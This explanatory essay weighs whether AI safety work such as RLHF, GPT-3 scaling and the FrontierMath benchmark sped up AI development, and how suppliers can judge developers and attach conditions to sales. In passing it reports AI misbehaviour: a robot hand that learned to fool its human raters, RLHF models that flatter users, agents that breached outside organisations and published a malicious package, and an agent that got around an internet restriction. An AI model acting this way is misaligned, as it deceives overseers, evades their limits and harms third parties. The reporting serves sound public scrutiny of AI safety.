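The usual example of a safety technique that made better products is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF trains it to give answers that people like. The standard version works like this:

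1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r that predicts these choices. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores 1 point more than B, the chance is 73 percent, and if it scores 2 points more, 88 percent.
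4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.
5. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from where it started. Each answer earns r − β log(P/P₀), where P is the chance that the model now gives the answer, P₀ is the chance that it gave it before step 4, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses about 0.46 points.

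The reward model makes the method practical because people don't have to judge every answer. In the first experiments, which Paul Christiano and colleagues published from OpenAI in 2017, the AI learned Atari games and simulated robot movements with human feedback on less than 1 percent of what it did.

#### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano explains that he always meant RLHF to be a first step towards methods for supervising AI on work that people can't judge unaided, such as having two models debate each other in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, these methods require a model to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that was impractical. He also thought researchers would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it.

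Christiano thinks the harm was small. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He also thinks that imitating good answers (step 1) works nearly as well as the whole procedure, and that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially.

He also doubts that withholding RLHF would have made anyone safer, because people would have underestimated what models could do and progress would have come in a larger jump later. He compares withholding it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

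#### How much did RLHF speed things up?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He estimated that ChatGPT advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

Christiano called Habryka's $10 billion figure unreasonable until he learned how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it, which Christiano could accept. They still disagreed about how much later advanced AI would have arrived if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Christiano thought 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka thought 8 to 16, partly because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building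 general AI. Habryka also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his estimates imply that RLHF brought advanced AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks.

Two OpenAI models provide a rough test of how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improves a model. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the second model was better by a real but modest amount. OpenAI may also have changed other things, such as the initial training text, so RLHF may not account for the whole improvement.

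However, a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average one. In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. Outsiders guessed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that the alternatives to RLHF didn't produce a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself much more than earlier models that also lacked RLHF.

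The accusation that RLHF advanced capabilities is therefore true, but the two men who argued about it most carefully disagree over weeks of AI progress rather than years. Christiano thinks a better argument that safety-minded people did harm is that they helped to train large language models at all.

### Companies founded for safety

The founders of three leading developers worried about AI from the beginning. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has said it might be best to pause as superintelligence gets close, so that researchers can study the systems in detail. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, partly because they distrusted DeepMind, which Google had bought. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute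 with its leaders and founded Anthropic, which they presented as the more safety-conscious company.

People worried about AI risk donated to or invested in all three early on. Critics say that each new company then needed so much computing power that it came to depend on a technology giant, and that it had to compete on capabilities to keep its funding. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team usually raises the risk, which suggests that starting new companies could be dangerous even if every founder was sincere.

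#### Did safety researchers start the race?

Much of the criticism concerns GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei was overseeing safety research there and wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with the people training it. He argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it could use its lead to make them safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips when a few dozen was considered a lot. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, which alerted researchers at other companies to what large models could do.

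Amodei's colleagues expected that if they didn't do this, somebody else soon would. Critics reply that Google had invented the transformer, the underlying design, but its leaders rejected a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model and changed their minds only when ChatGPT frightened them. Chinese investors also waited for ChatGPT. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

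That guess may be too high, because Google had its own large language models, LaMDA and PaLM, before ChatGPT came out. But Google built them after GPT-3 had demonstrated the approach, so they don't prove that Google would have moved as quickly on its own. Even one year would be several times Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT.

Christiano defends early scaling on different grounds. He argues that if developers had moved more slowly, chips would have kept improving and someone could later have scaled up very suddenly. He thinks this effect outweighed the whole benefit of the extra safety work that a slower pace would have allowed. Critics object that buying chips leads manufacturers to produce more, so early scaling may not reduce the jump possible later.

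#### Anthropic's argument for working at the frontier

Anthropic argues that safety researchers need to study highly capable models, and that the company can get them only by building them. It also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which its rivals feel pressure to match its safety commitments and governments eventually turn them into law. In March 2023 Anthropic said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research. It also said it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

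Anthropic held Claude back and gave up the chance to launch a chatbot months before ChatGPT, which is good evidence that it meant what it said. But it began to release Claude models in 2023, after rivals had narrowed the gap. That year it also pitched investors a model ten times more capable than any then available, which *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises. In July 2023 its models could read about 75,000 words at once, more than ChatGPT could, and in October 2024 it released an early agent that could operate a computer. A critic who lists these steps still considers Anthropic less reckless than OpenAI, but doesn't think that is good enough.

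People who defend supporting such companies worry that a campaign to shame AI developers would mostly affect the ones whose staff can feel ashamed, and that if those companies slowed down, the lead would pass to others that take severe risks less seriously. The argument for selling Alder the programming simulator is similar, and both depend on a careful company staying careful under pressure.

Of the four accusations, this one has the most evidence. People who feared a race founded companies that took part in one, and their early work drew others in. It is harder to say whether they made a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's position helped Amodei get a hearing when he called for a slower pace in September 2026, but nobody knows how many companies would have needed to slow down if he and his colleagues had never scaled up GPT-3.

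### FrontierMath and the test that a developer paid for

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems unpublished, and many people assumed that no developer could see them. In December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored a little over 25 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models, according to Fortune (2025). On the same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

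According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It can see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

These terms gave OpenAI something its rivals couldn't get. Epoch had in effect selected a customer, though there is no sign that OpenAI's safety record influenced this. Epoch approached several potential funders, and OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise.

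#### How a test can speed up development

Training a model on a benchmark's answers would be the crudest misuse of it, and would make the results worthless. A subtler misuse would be to build a better model with the benchmark's help, without training on any of the problems. For example, a developer could try twenty changes to a small model, run each version on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score. To do this, it needs to run the test whenever it likes. A rival that gets one score from Epoch for each finished model learns much less.

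Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics wanted the promise to be in writing and to cover the subtler use too. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since outsiders couldn't check it and companies often train on test data without noticing. OpenAI replied that it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's contributors had begun writing problems only about three months before the o3 announcement, which makes OpenAI's claim more believable.

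Some people thought the worry about acceleration was exaggerated because OpenAI already had a vast supply of hard problems to train on. One defender expected the benefit of informing the world about AI progress to outweigh any speed-up, but accepted that Epoch had been wrong to keep the arrangement quiet.

#### The dispute over disclosure

Besiroglu apologised and explained that, until around the o3 launch, the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who the funder was or that it had access to the problems. He said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In its clarification, Epoch added that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it had told a few of them, but not systematically.

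Epoch's first explanation caused more trouble. Besiroglu wrote that a holdout set, which OpenAI hadn't seen, let Epoch verify models' abilities independently, but a forum user called bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that the set didn't exist yet. Epoch's lead mathematician said Epoch hadn't yet verified the 25 percent score, though he personally believed it.

Epoch admitted to the concealment, but no public evidence shows that FrontierMath improved OpenAI's models. The concealment still harmed contributors. Some may have thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous progress, and they lost the chance to decide whether they also wanted to work for OpenAI.

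#### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other Epoch employees, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, left to start Mechanize, which announced that it would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for "the full automation of the economy". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported heavy online criticism of the announcement. People who already suspected Epoch of helping developers saw the founders' move as confirmation.

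The company began with programming environments, and early in 2026 investors valued it at $500 million. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that by August it had about 35 staff and Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) describes a non-exclusive licence to the technology, with some employees moving to Google. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google completed the deal and that Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August. All three accounts rely on reporting by Business Insider.

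Besiroglu had gone from a non-profit that measures AI to a frontier developer in about 16 months. The move is understandable because someone who spends years finding out what models can't do also learns which missing abilities developers would pay to add. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath and also backed Mechanize.

Still, three people leaving an organisation doesn't show that the work they did there was harmful. Epoch's figures on chips and computing power are useful to governments and to critics of AI companies, whatever its former staff do. The case better supports the narrower warning that paying for AI measurement also trains people who can build capabilities.

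### What the safety label is worth

A developer can benefit from employing safety researchers even if their research never improves a model. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that a serious-looking safety team helps a developer recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win over customers. It also argues that safety methods can't keep up with the growing complexity of models, that the research helps companies sell more useful systems, and that managers under competitive pressure can order safety staff to do other work.

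The critic is especially unhappy with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and lists jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the listings were for ordinary software engineering or IT support and appeared under a heading that described them as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. The critic wrote to the charity about several of them, and it removed one.

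80,000 Hours replied that working at a leading developer can be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety. It thinks some of these jobs reduce risk directly, and others give people skills and connections. It also publishes warnings about the possible harm, but the critic pointed out that many people apply straight from the listing without reading them.

#### Would refusing the job change anything?

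One commenter defended taking such jobs because the developer would otherwise hire someone less skilled and less worried about safety, and would still advertise its safety team, only slightly less convincingly. The commenter also argued that colleagues tend to adopt each other's beliefs, so each worried employee makes the company a little more careful. The commenter even thought that ordinary capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, because managers find it harder to dismiss an engineer's fears about safety than a safety researcher's.

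The critic answered that this considers only one applicant at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending these employers, a whole community would learn that something was wrong. A developer with a hundred respected researchers could lose any one of them without outsiders noticing, but if all of them left together, it would lose much of its reputation for safety.

The defence that "someone else would do it" is least true of the people who contribute most to a developer's safety label. A developer can easily replace someone who writes ordinary code, but not someone whose name reassures regulators and recruits. The people who are hardest to replace may also have the most influence inside the company, so this doesn't show that they should leave.

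Open hostility would have drawbacks too. Developers pay for safety research and let their safety teams work on the newest models, and a movement that tried to shut those companies down might lose this access. It might also turn AI researchers who are now neutral or friendly against safety work, much as oil workers resent environmentalists.

This accusation has the least evidence for or against it. A good reputation for safety plausibly attracts engineers, but nobody appears to have measured how many of them would otherwise have worked elsewhere. A survey of recent recruits would be a cheap way to start.

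A supplier that selects its customers can't avoid the problem, because each selection also labels the customer. If Fellgate announces that it serves Alder and not Cinder, Alder can use the announcement in its job advertisements. The announcement may be worth more to Alder than the 2 days of work it would save by using Fellgate's simulator instead of a rival's. If Fellgate has misjudged Alder, the label does more harm than supplying the simulator does.

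### How to tell a true accusation from a false one

Almost any useful safety work will help capabilities slightly, so showing that it did so isn't enough to justify the accusation. A fair judgement also depends on who adopted the work, what they used it for, how soon it would have appeared anyway and whether it improved safety. RLHF and FrontierMath differ on these criteria.

#### Adoption and purpose

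If only safety researchers use a method, it is unlikely to have advanced capabilities much. This doesn't apply to RLHF, because some of Christiano's own team went on to use it in OpenAI's products, and it became a standard way to train chatbots. Only one user had privileged access to FrontierMath, but that user was a frontier developer.

The inventor's purpose matters less than the user's. Christiano wanted to study supervision, but companies adopted RLHF because customers prefer a chatbot that does what they ask. OpenAI used FrontierMath to evaluate o3 and advertise the result. If it did only that, the accusation that the benchmark became a training target is false. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how often it ran the problems, and on which models, while developing o3.

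#### What would have happened anyway

Habryka doubted that RLHF was inevitable, because between GPT-3 and ChatGPT the only developer besides OpenAI to set it up was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano thought the ChatGPT team would have done RLHF or something equally good without him.

One of his critics pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little harm but also little good. He replied that the main effect of most science is that something gets done sooner or better. That is reasonable, but it only justifies his work if the extra time was useful for safety. He admitted that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, and that they turned out to need models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF.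 He considers this the most convincing argument that his work had little impact.

FrontierMath was probably easier to replace. An outsider estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is very little for OpenAI. OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems, although some might have refused to work for it. Epoch's organisation and reputation may therefore have saved OpenAI some months, but probably not years.

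#### Was the safety gain real?

RLHF made models politer and less likely to help with obviously harmful requests, but it also created new problems. According to *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, RLHF rewards a model for saying whatever people find convincing and agreeable, whether or not it is true. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the people watching thought it had succeeded. The compendium also cites evidence that larger models trained with RLHF flatter their users more, which fits the *Safetywashing* study's results for sycophancy.

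These failures partly support Christiano, who wanted researchers to find out how the simple method goes wrong. His critics can reply that companies released the method to millions of people without waiting for fixes. Christiano agrees that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment, and that each project has to be justified separately.

FrontierMath contributed to safety by letting the public see how quickly AI was improving at mathematics. This was useful, but it didn't depend on OpenAI seeing the solutions. With a different funder or a better contract, Epoch could have kept the solutions private and published the same scores.

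For a supplier, the most useful difference between the two cases is whether the gain in safety can be separated from the gain in usefulness. RLHF produces both by making a model do what people want, so nobody could have had one without the other. Epoch could have separated them with FrontierMath. Fellgate can do the same with a test for dangerous capabilities if it runs the test itself and gives Cinder only the result, though Cinder will pay less for a score than for the questions.

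### Which AI start-ups are net positive?

The launch of Mechanize prompted the 2025 discussion *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* The Coordinal Research member who started the discussion had been getting contradictory advice for three years. People dismissed evaluation companies as doing the developers' work for them, research on jailbreaks as missing the core of the problem, and tools for automating safety research as simply capabilities work. Sometimes a person reversed their opinion of a company within a month.

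The replies were also inconsistent. Habryka, who had strongly criticised RLHF, thought nearly all start-ups were good for the world. In his view, the exceptions were mostly companies trying to build very powerful general AI or speed up AI research. He warned that people worried about AI are unusually likely to start such companies, because they expected these technologies before other investors did and can profit from that.

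Another commenter claimed that every for-profit company founded by safety-conscious people had done net harm, then narrowed this to developers of general-purpose frontier models. A third sorted companies into groups:

| Verdict | Kind of company | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Net positive | Interpretability, alignment, evaluations or security | Goodfire, Gray Swan, Conjecture |
| Neutral or debatable | Uses AI for a specific purpose | Midjourney, Suno, Replit, Cursor |
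| Neutral or debatable | Works at the frontier with a strong safety culture | Anthropic |
| Net negative | Aims at general AI without a serious commitment to safety | Keen Technologies |

Anthropic is debatable on this list but net negative by the previous commenter's rule. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is neutral or debatable here, but Habryka considered both it and the music generator Suno good for the world. He acknowledged that such companies might draw investment into AI, which could make them net negative.

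Some of the disagreement was about the meaning of "net positive". Habryka counted all the benefits of a product, including the help that Midjourney's pictures had given his own forum, and saw no reason why every company should serve AI safety. Others wanted to know which companies would reduce the risks of AI, which most good companies don't do because they work on other things. Agreeing on a meaning would settle the dispute about Midjourney but not the one about Anthropic, where people agree on what the company does and disagree about what its rivals would have done without it.

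## How suppliers judge developers and hold them to conditions

Like Anthropic, Alder is hard to judge. Outsiders can check that it has a large safety team and has published its conditions for stopping training, but neither fact proves that it would stop if those conditions were met.

### What a supplier can see

There are five main kinds of public evidence about a developer:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
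|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | What the developer promises to do, and at what level of danger | The developer can rewrite it |
| System card (a report that accompanies a new model) | Test results, known faults and safeguards | The developer writes it and chooses what to include |
| Independent rating | How developers compare on the same criteria | It depends heavily on what developers disclose |
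| Incident report | How models and staff behaved when something went wrong | Open developers can look worse than secretive ones |
| Outside audit | Whether practice matches policy | Few exist, and the developer controls access |

Audits can give outsiders the most access to a company. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, although some confidential information can be redacted. Fellgate is too small to get similar access, but it can read what METR publishes.

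A developer's internal priorities are much harder to observe. Fellgate can't attend the meeting where Cinder's safety team asks for a delay and its sales team asks for a launch, but if Cinder publishes its rules, Fellgate can find out who makes the final decision. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. They also found it unclear whether any group inside Google DeepMind can halt a launch without the executives.

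Suppliers often don't know how customers use their products either. Anthropic, which supplies models to the US military, has this problem. Press reports linked its technology to a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Amodei conceded he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system. He maintained that even such a use wouldn't cross the company's red lines, because a human kept the final decision.

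A supplier's own order book gives it evidence that most outsiders lack. If Cinder orders 500 programming tasks and no fault-finding tasks, Fellgate learns something about Cinder's priorities. The evidence is weak, since Cinder may build its fault-finding tasks in-house, but Cinder didn't place the orders to impress anyone.

### The latest independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded each company in six areas, which contain 37 indicators in total. They applied absolute standards and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

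These are the overall results from the Future of Life Institute, with grades for the three areas that matter most to a supplier worried about severe risks:

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | F | D+ |
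| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The index distinguishes groups of companies more reliably than it distinguishes companies with similar scores. If the seven reviewers count equally, one who lowered Anthropic's grade by a full letter in every area would cut its score by 0.14. Anthropic would still lead OpenAI if two reviewers did this, but not if three did. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta would remain after four such changes. The ratings therefore give Fellgate a better reason to refuse xAI than to choose Anthropic over OpenAI.

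Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ on existential safety, the area closest to Fellgate's worries. Their similarity matters because, in the model by Jensen and colleagues, helping the more careful of two similar developers often made the outcome less safe. Anthropic's clearest advantage is in governance, where its grade is a full letter higher.

The index measures openness as well as safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company that does good work in private will score badly. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Fellgate may reasonably hold secrecy against a customer, because it can't verify work it can't see, but a secretive company isn't necessarily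 careless.

### How quickly a judgement can date

A supplier that chose Anthropic in January 2026 for its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate would have seen that promise weakened in February, when Anthropic replaced the policy containing it. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse the change, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

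A company that weakens a promise hasn't necessarily become less careful. Anthropic may have cared less about pausing than before, or it may have decided that a pause would only let a less careful rival take the lead. It may also have admitted what it would have done all along. A supplier can't tell from the policy's text which of these explanations is right.

The index was soon out of date because its evidence ended on 3 June. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

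OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks, while Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused more training after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, and the company reportedly shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

A supplier could take the breaches as evidence that neither company had its agents under control, or the pauses as evidence that both would give up some speed for safety, even after weakening their promises to do so. Both companies also deserve some credit for their disclosures, though OpenAI deserves less because the victim had already announced the attack.

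A calculation with invented figures shows how such evidence can cancel out. Suppose Fellgate thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Alder is careful, and that a careless developer is twice as likely as a careful one to drop a safety pledge. If Alder drops its pledge, the chance that it is careful falls to 54 percent. Suppose a careful developer is also twice as likely as a careless one to stop training after an accident. If Alder then does so, the chance returns to 70 percent, so a supplier that considered only the dropped pledge would have judged Alder too harshly.

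### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In May 2026, Elon Musk claimed he had applied a test of this kind before renting computing power to Anthropic. His rocket company, SpaceX, had absorbed his AI company, xAI, which trains the Grok models, so SpaceX was both Anthropic's supplier and its competitor.

On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity. SpaceX's prospectus in June described a larger deal for about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months.

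#### Musk's test

In February, Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic" and "evil". In May, he wrote that its senior staff had impressed him when he spent a lot of time with them the previous week to learn how they made sure its Claude models were good for humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes his promise that SpaceX would supply computers to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". Musk added that SpaceX reserved the right to take the computers back if a customer's AI harmed humanity.

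Musk doesn't appear to have published any criteria for either judgement. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, which made the arrangement a new supply risk for Anthropic. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the press release didn't include the right to reclaim the computers, and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

#### The 180-day term

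In late May, Musk said the deal was a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as saying SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the computers back "if compute gets super tight". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center* notes that this didn't quite match SpaceX's filing, which seemed to describe a three-year deal.

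The final prospectus mostly resolves the conflict. The agreements ran until May 2029, but after the first three months either side could give 90 days' notice to end them, so the shortest possible lease was about 180 days.

SpaceX's lawyers also discussed the exit clause in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, which had asked whether SpaceX should publish the contracts. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the lawyers argued that SpaceX didn't substantially depend on Anthropic, because either side could leave and SpaceX could easily rent the computers to someone else.

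This makes the disputed clause less important. SpaceX could end the lease for any reason with enough notice, so it didn't need to prove harm to humanity to leave. A separate right to reclaim the computers would matter only if it let SpaceX act during the first three months or without waiting 90 days.

#### What happened when the 180 days ran out

Counting from the announcement, the 180 days ended on 2 November. By then, the companies had already expanded the deal, as Anthropic revealed on 26 October in the filing for its own stock market listing:

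| | Terms in June | Terms in October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Largest possible total | About $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date to give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic expected full capacity in December. The first agreement could finish in April 2027 and the second between late May and late June, depending on when in January and March their fixed periods end.

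On 11 November, a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X, with the claim that the SpaceX contract wouldn't continue past mid-2027. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) says that neither company confirmed it and that nobody had reported a cancellation notice. Musk replied that SpaceX would willingly take the capacity back but he expected the opposite.

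A week later, Musk said at a conference that Anthropic most likely planned to ask for another 10 gigawatts of computing power. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* points out that this was only possible future demand, with no order or contract. Musk also renewed his condition, saying in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO* that he would end the contracts if he thought Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world". However, the published terms didn't allow SpaceX to give notice until January.

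#### Was safety the reason?

The commercial reasons were enough to explain the lease without any concern for humanity. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and wanted a famous customer to show investors. An analyst quoted by Roytburg estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, and thought Musk wouldn't want billions of dollars' worth of chips to sit idle.

SpaceX also had trouble using Colossus 1 itself. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report of ageing network equipment, a mixture of chip generations and delays connecting the site to two others more than ten miles away. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google.

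Musk's meetings with Anthropic may still have mattered. He had attacked the company in public, and he could have refused to deal with it even if that lost SpaceX money. But SpaceX had good financial reasons to accept Anthropic as a customer, so his approval is weak evidence of how he would act if safety and money conflicted. A profitable customer that SpaceX turned away would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have reported one.

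In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations, which was a small test of the condition. SpaceX later expanded the lease. Musk could fairly reply that three break-ins don't amount to harming humanity, but without published criteria nobody can tell what would count as such harm.

Leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic may have favoured safety, whatever Musk's reasons were. It moved computers that might have trained Grok from xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's ratings, to Anthropic, which came first. But the benefit is smaller than this suggests, because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 and found Colossus 1 hard to use, and because the rent helps to pay for SpaceX's own AI work.

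### Windsurf and Cursor

AI developers also act as suppliers when they sell access to their models, and they have refused customers for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, which makes AI programming tools, had received less than five days' notice, according to its chief executive. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for long-term customers.

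Windsurf could still get some access to Claude through other companies that hosted the model. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July. Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access, as one would expect if it had objected to OpenAI as the buyer.

OpenAI made a similar decision after SpaceX bought Cursor, another maker of programming tools. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. That gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice, far more than Windsurf had.

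In both cases, the supplier reacted when a rival took control of its customer, or looked likely to. Such events are public and easy to date, and the supplier protected its own business by acting on them. Safety conditions are usually harder to enforce, because people can argue for months about whether a developer has become careless, and acting on the answer costs the supplier money.

### 80,000 Hours and the supply of people

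80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to show its readers, so it practises customer selection as a supplier of people.

In July 2024, Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board. OpenAI had recently faced criticism for pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage it. Arnold thought conduct like this made the company untrustworthy, including as a place to do safety work.

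Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe. The job board had therefore stopped listing OpenAI jobs that were only loosely connected to safety, but still listed those in information security and direct safety research. He said that a listing didn't endorse the employer, since someone can do good work at an organisation whose mission they disagree with.

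This policy resembles selling a safety-only service to every developer while refusing to sell some of them a capability input. 80,000 Hours also changed its policy when new evidence about the developer appeared.

The policy's weakness is that managers can give safety staff other work, and 80,000 Hours has no contract with the employer that would prevent it.

Arnold's proposal would put more pressure on OpenAI, especially if other organisations followed. Barnes' narrower policy gives up most of that pressure to keep placing people in the jobs he thinks are useful. Barnes' policy is the better choice if those employees can change what OpenAI does, but not if they mainly improve its reputation.

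### Which conditions a supplier can enforce

A supplier that can't be sure about a developer can still sell to it on conditions. Let g be what the developer gains by breaking a condition, q the chance that the supplier finds out, and L what the developer loses if caught. A developer that cares only about its own interests will keep the condition when

qL > g.

Suppose Fellgate sells fault-finding tasks to Cinder on condition that Cinder uses them only to train a model that monitors other models. Cinder would save 5 days of work by also using them on its main model. If Fellgate found out and stopped deliveries, Cinder would buy from a rival and lose only 2 days, so it would break the condition even if it were certain to be caught. If losing Fellgate delayed Cinder by 20 days instead, a 30 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it, because the expected loss of 6 days (0.3 × 20)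 would exceed the 5 days saved. A contract could also increase Cinder's loss by setting a payment for each breach, provided Fellgate could afford to sue.

#### Use limits

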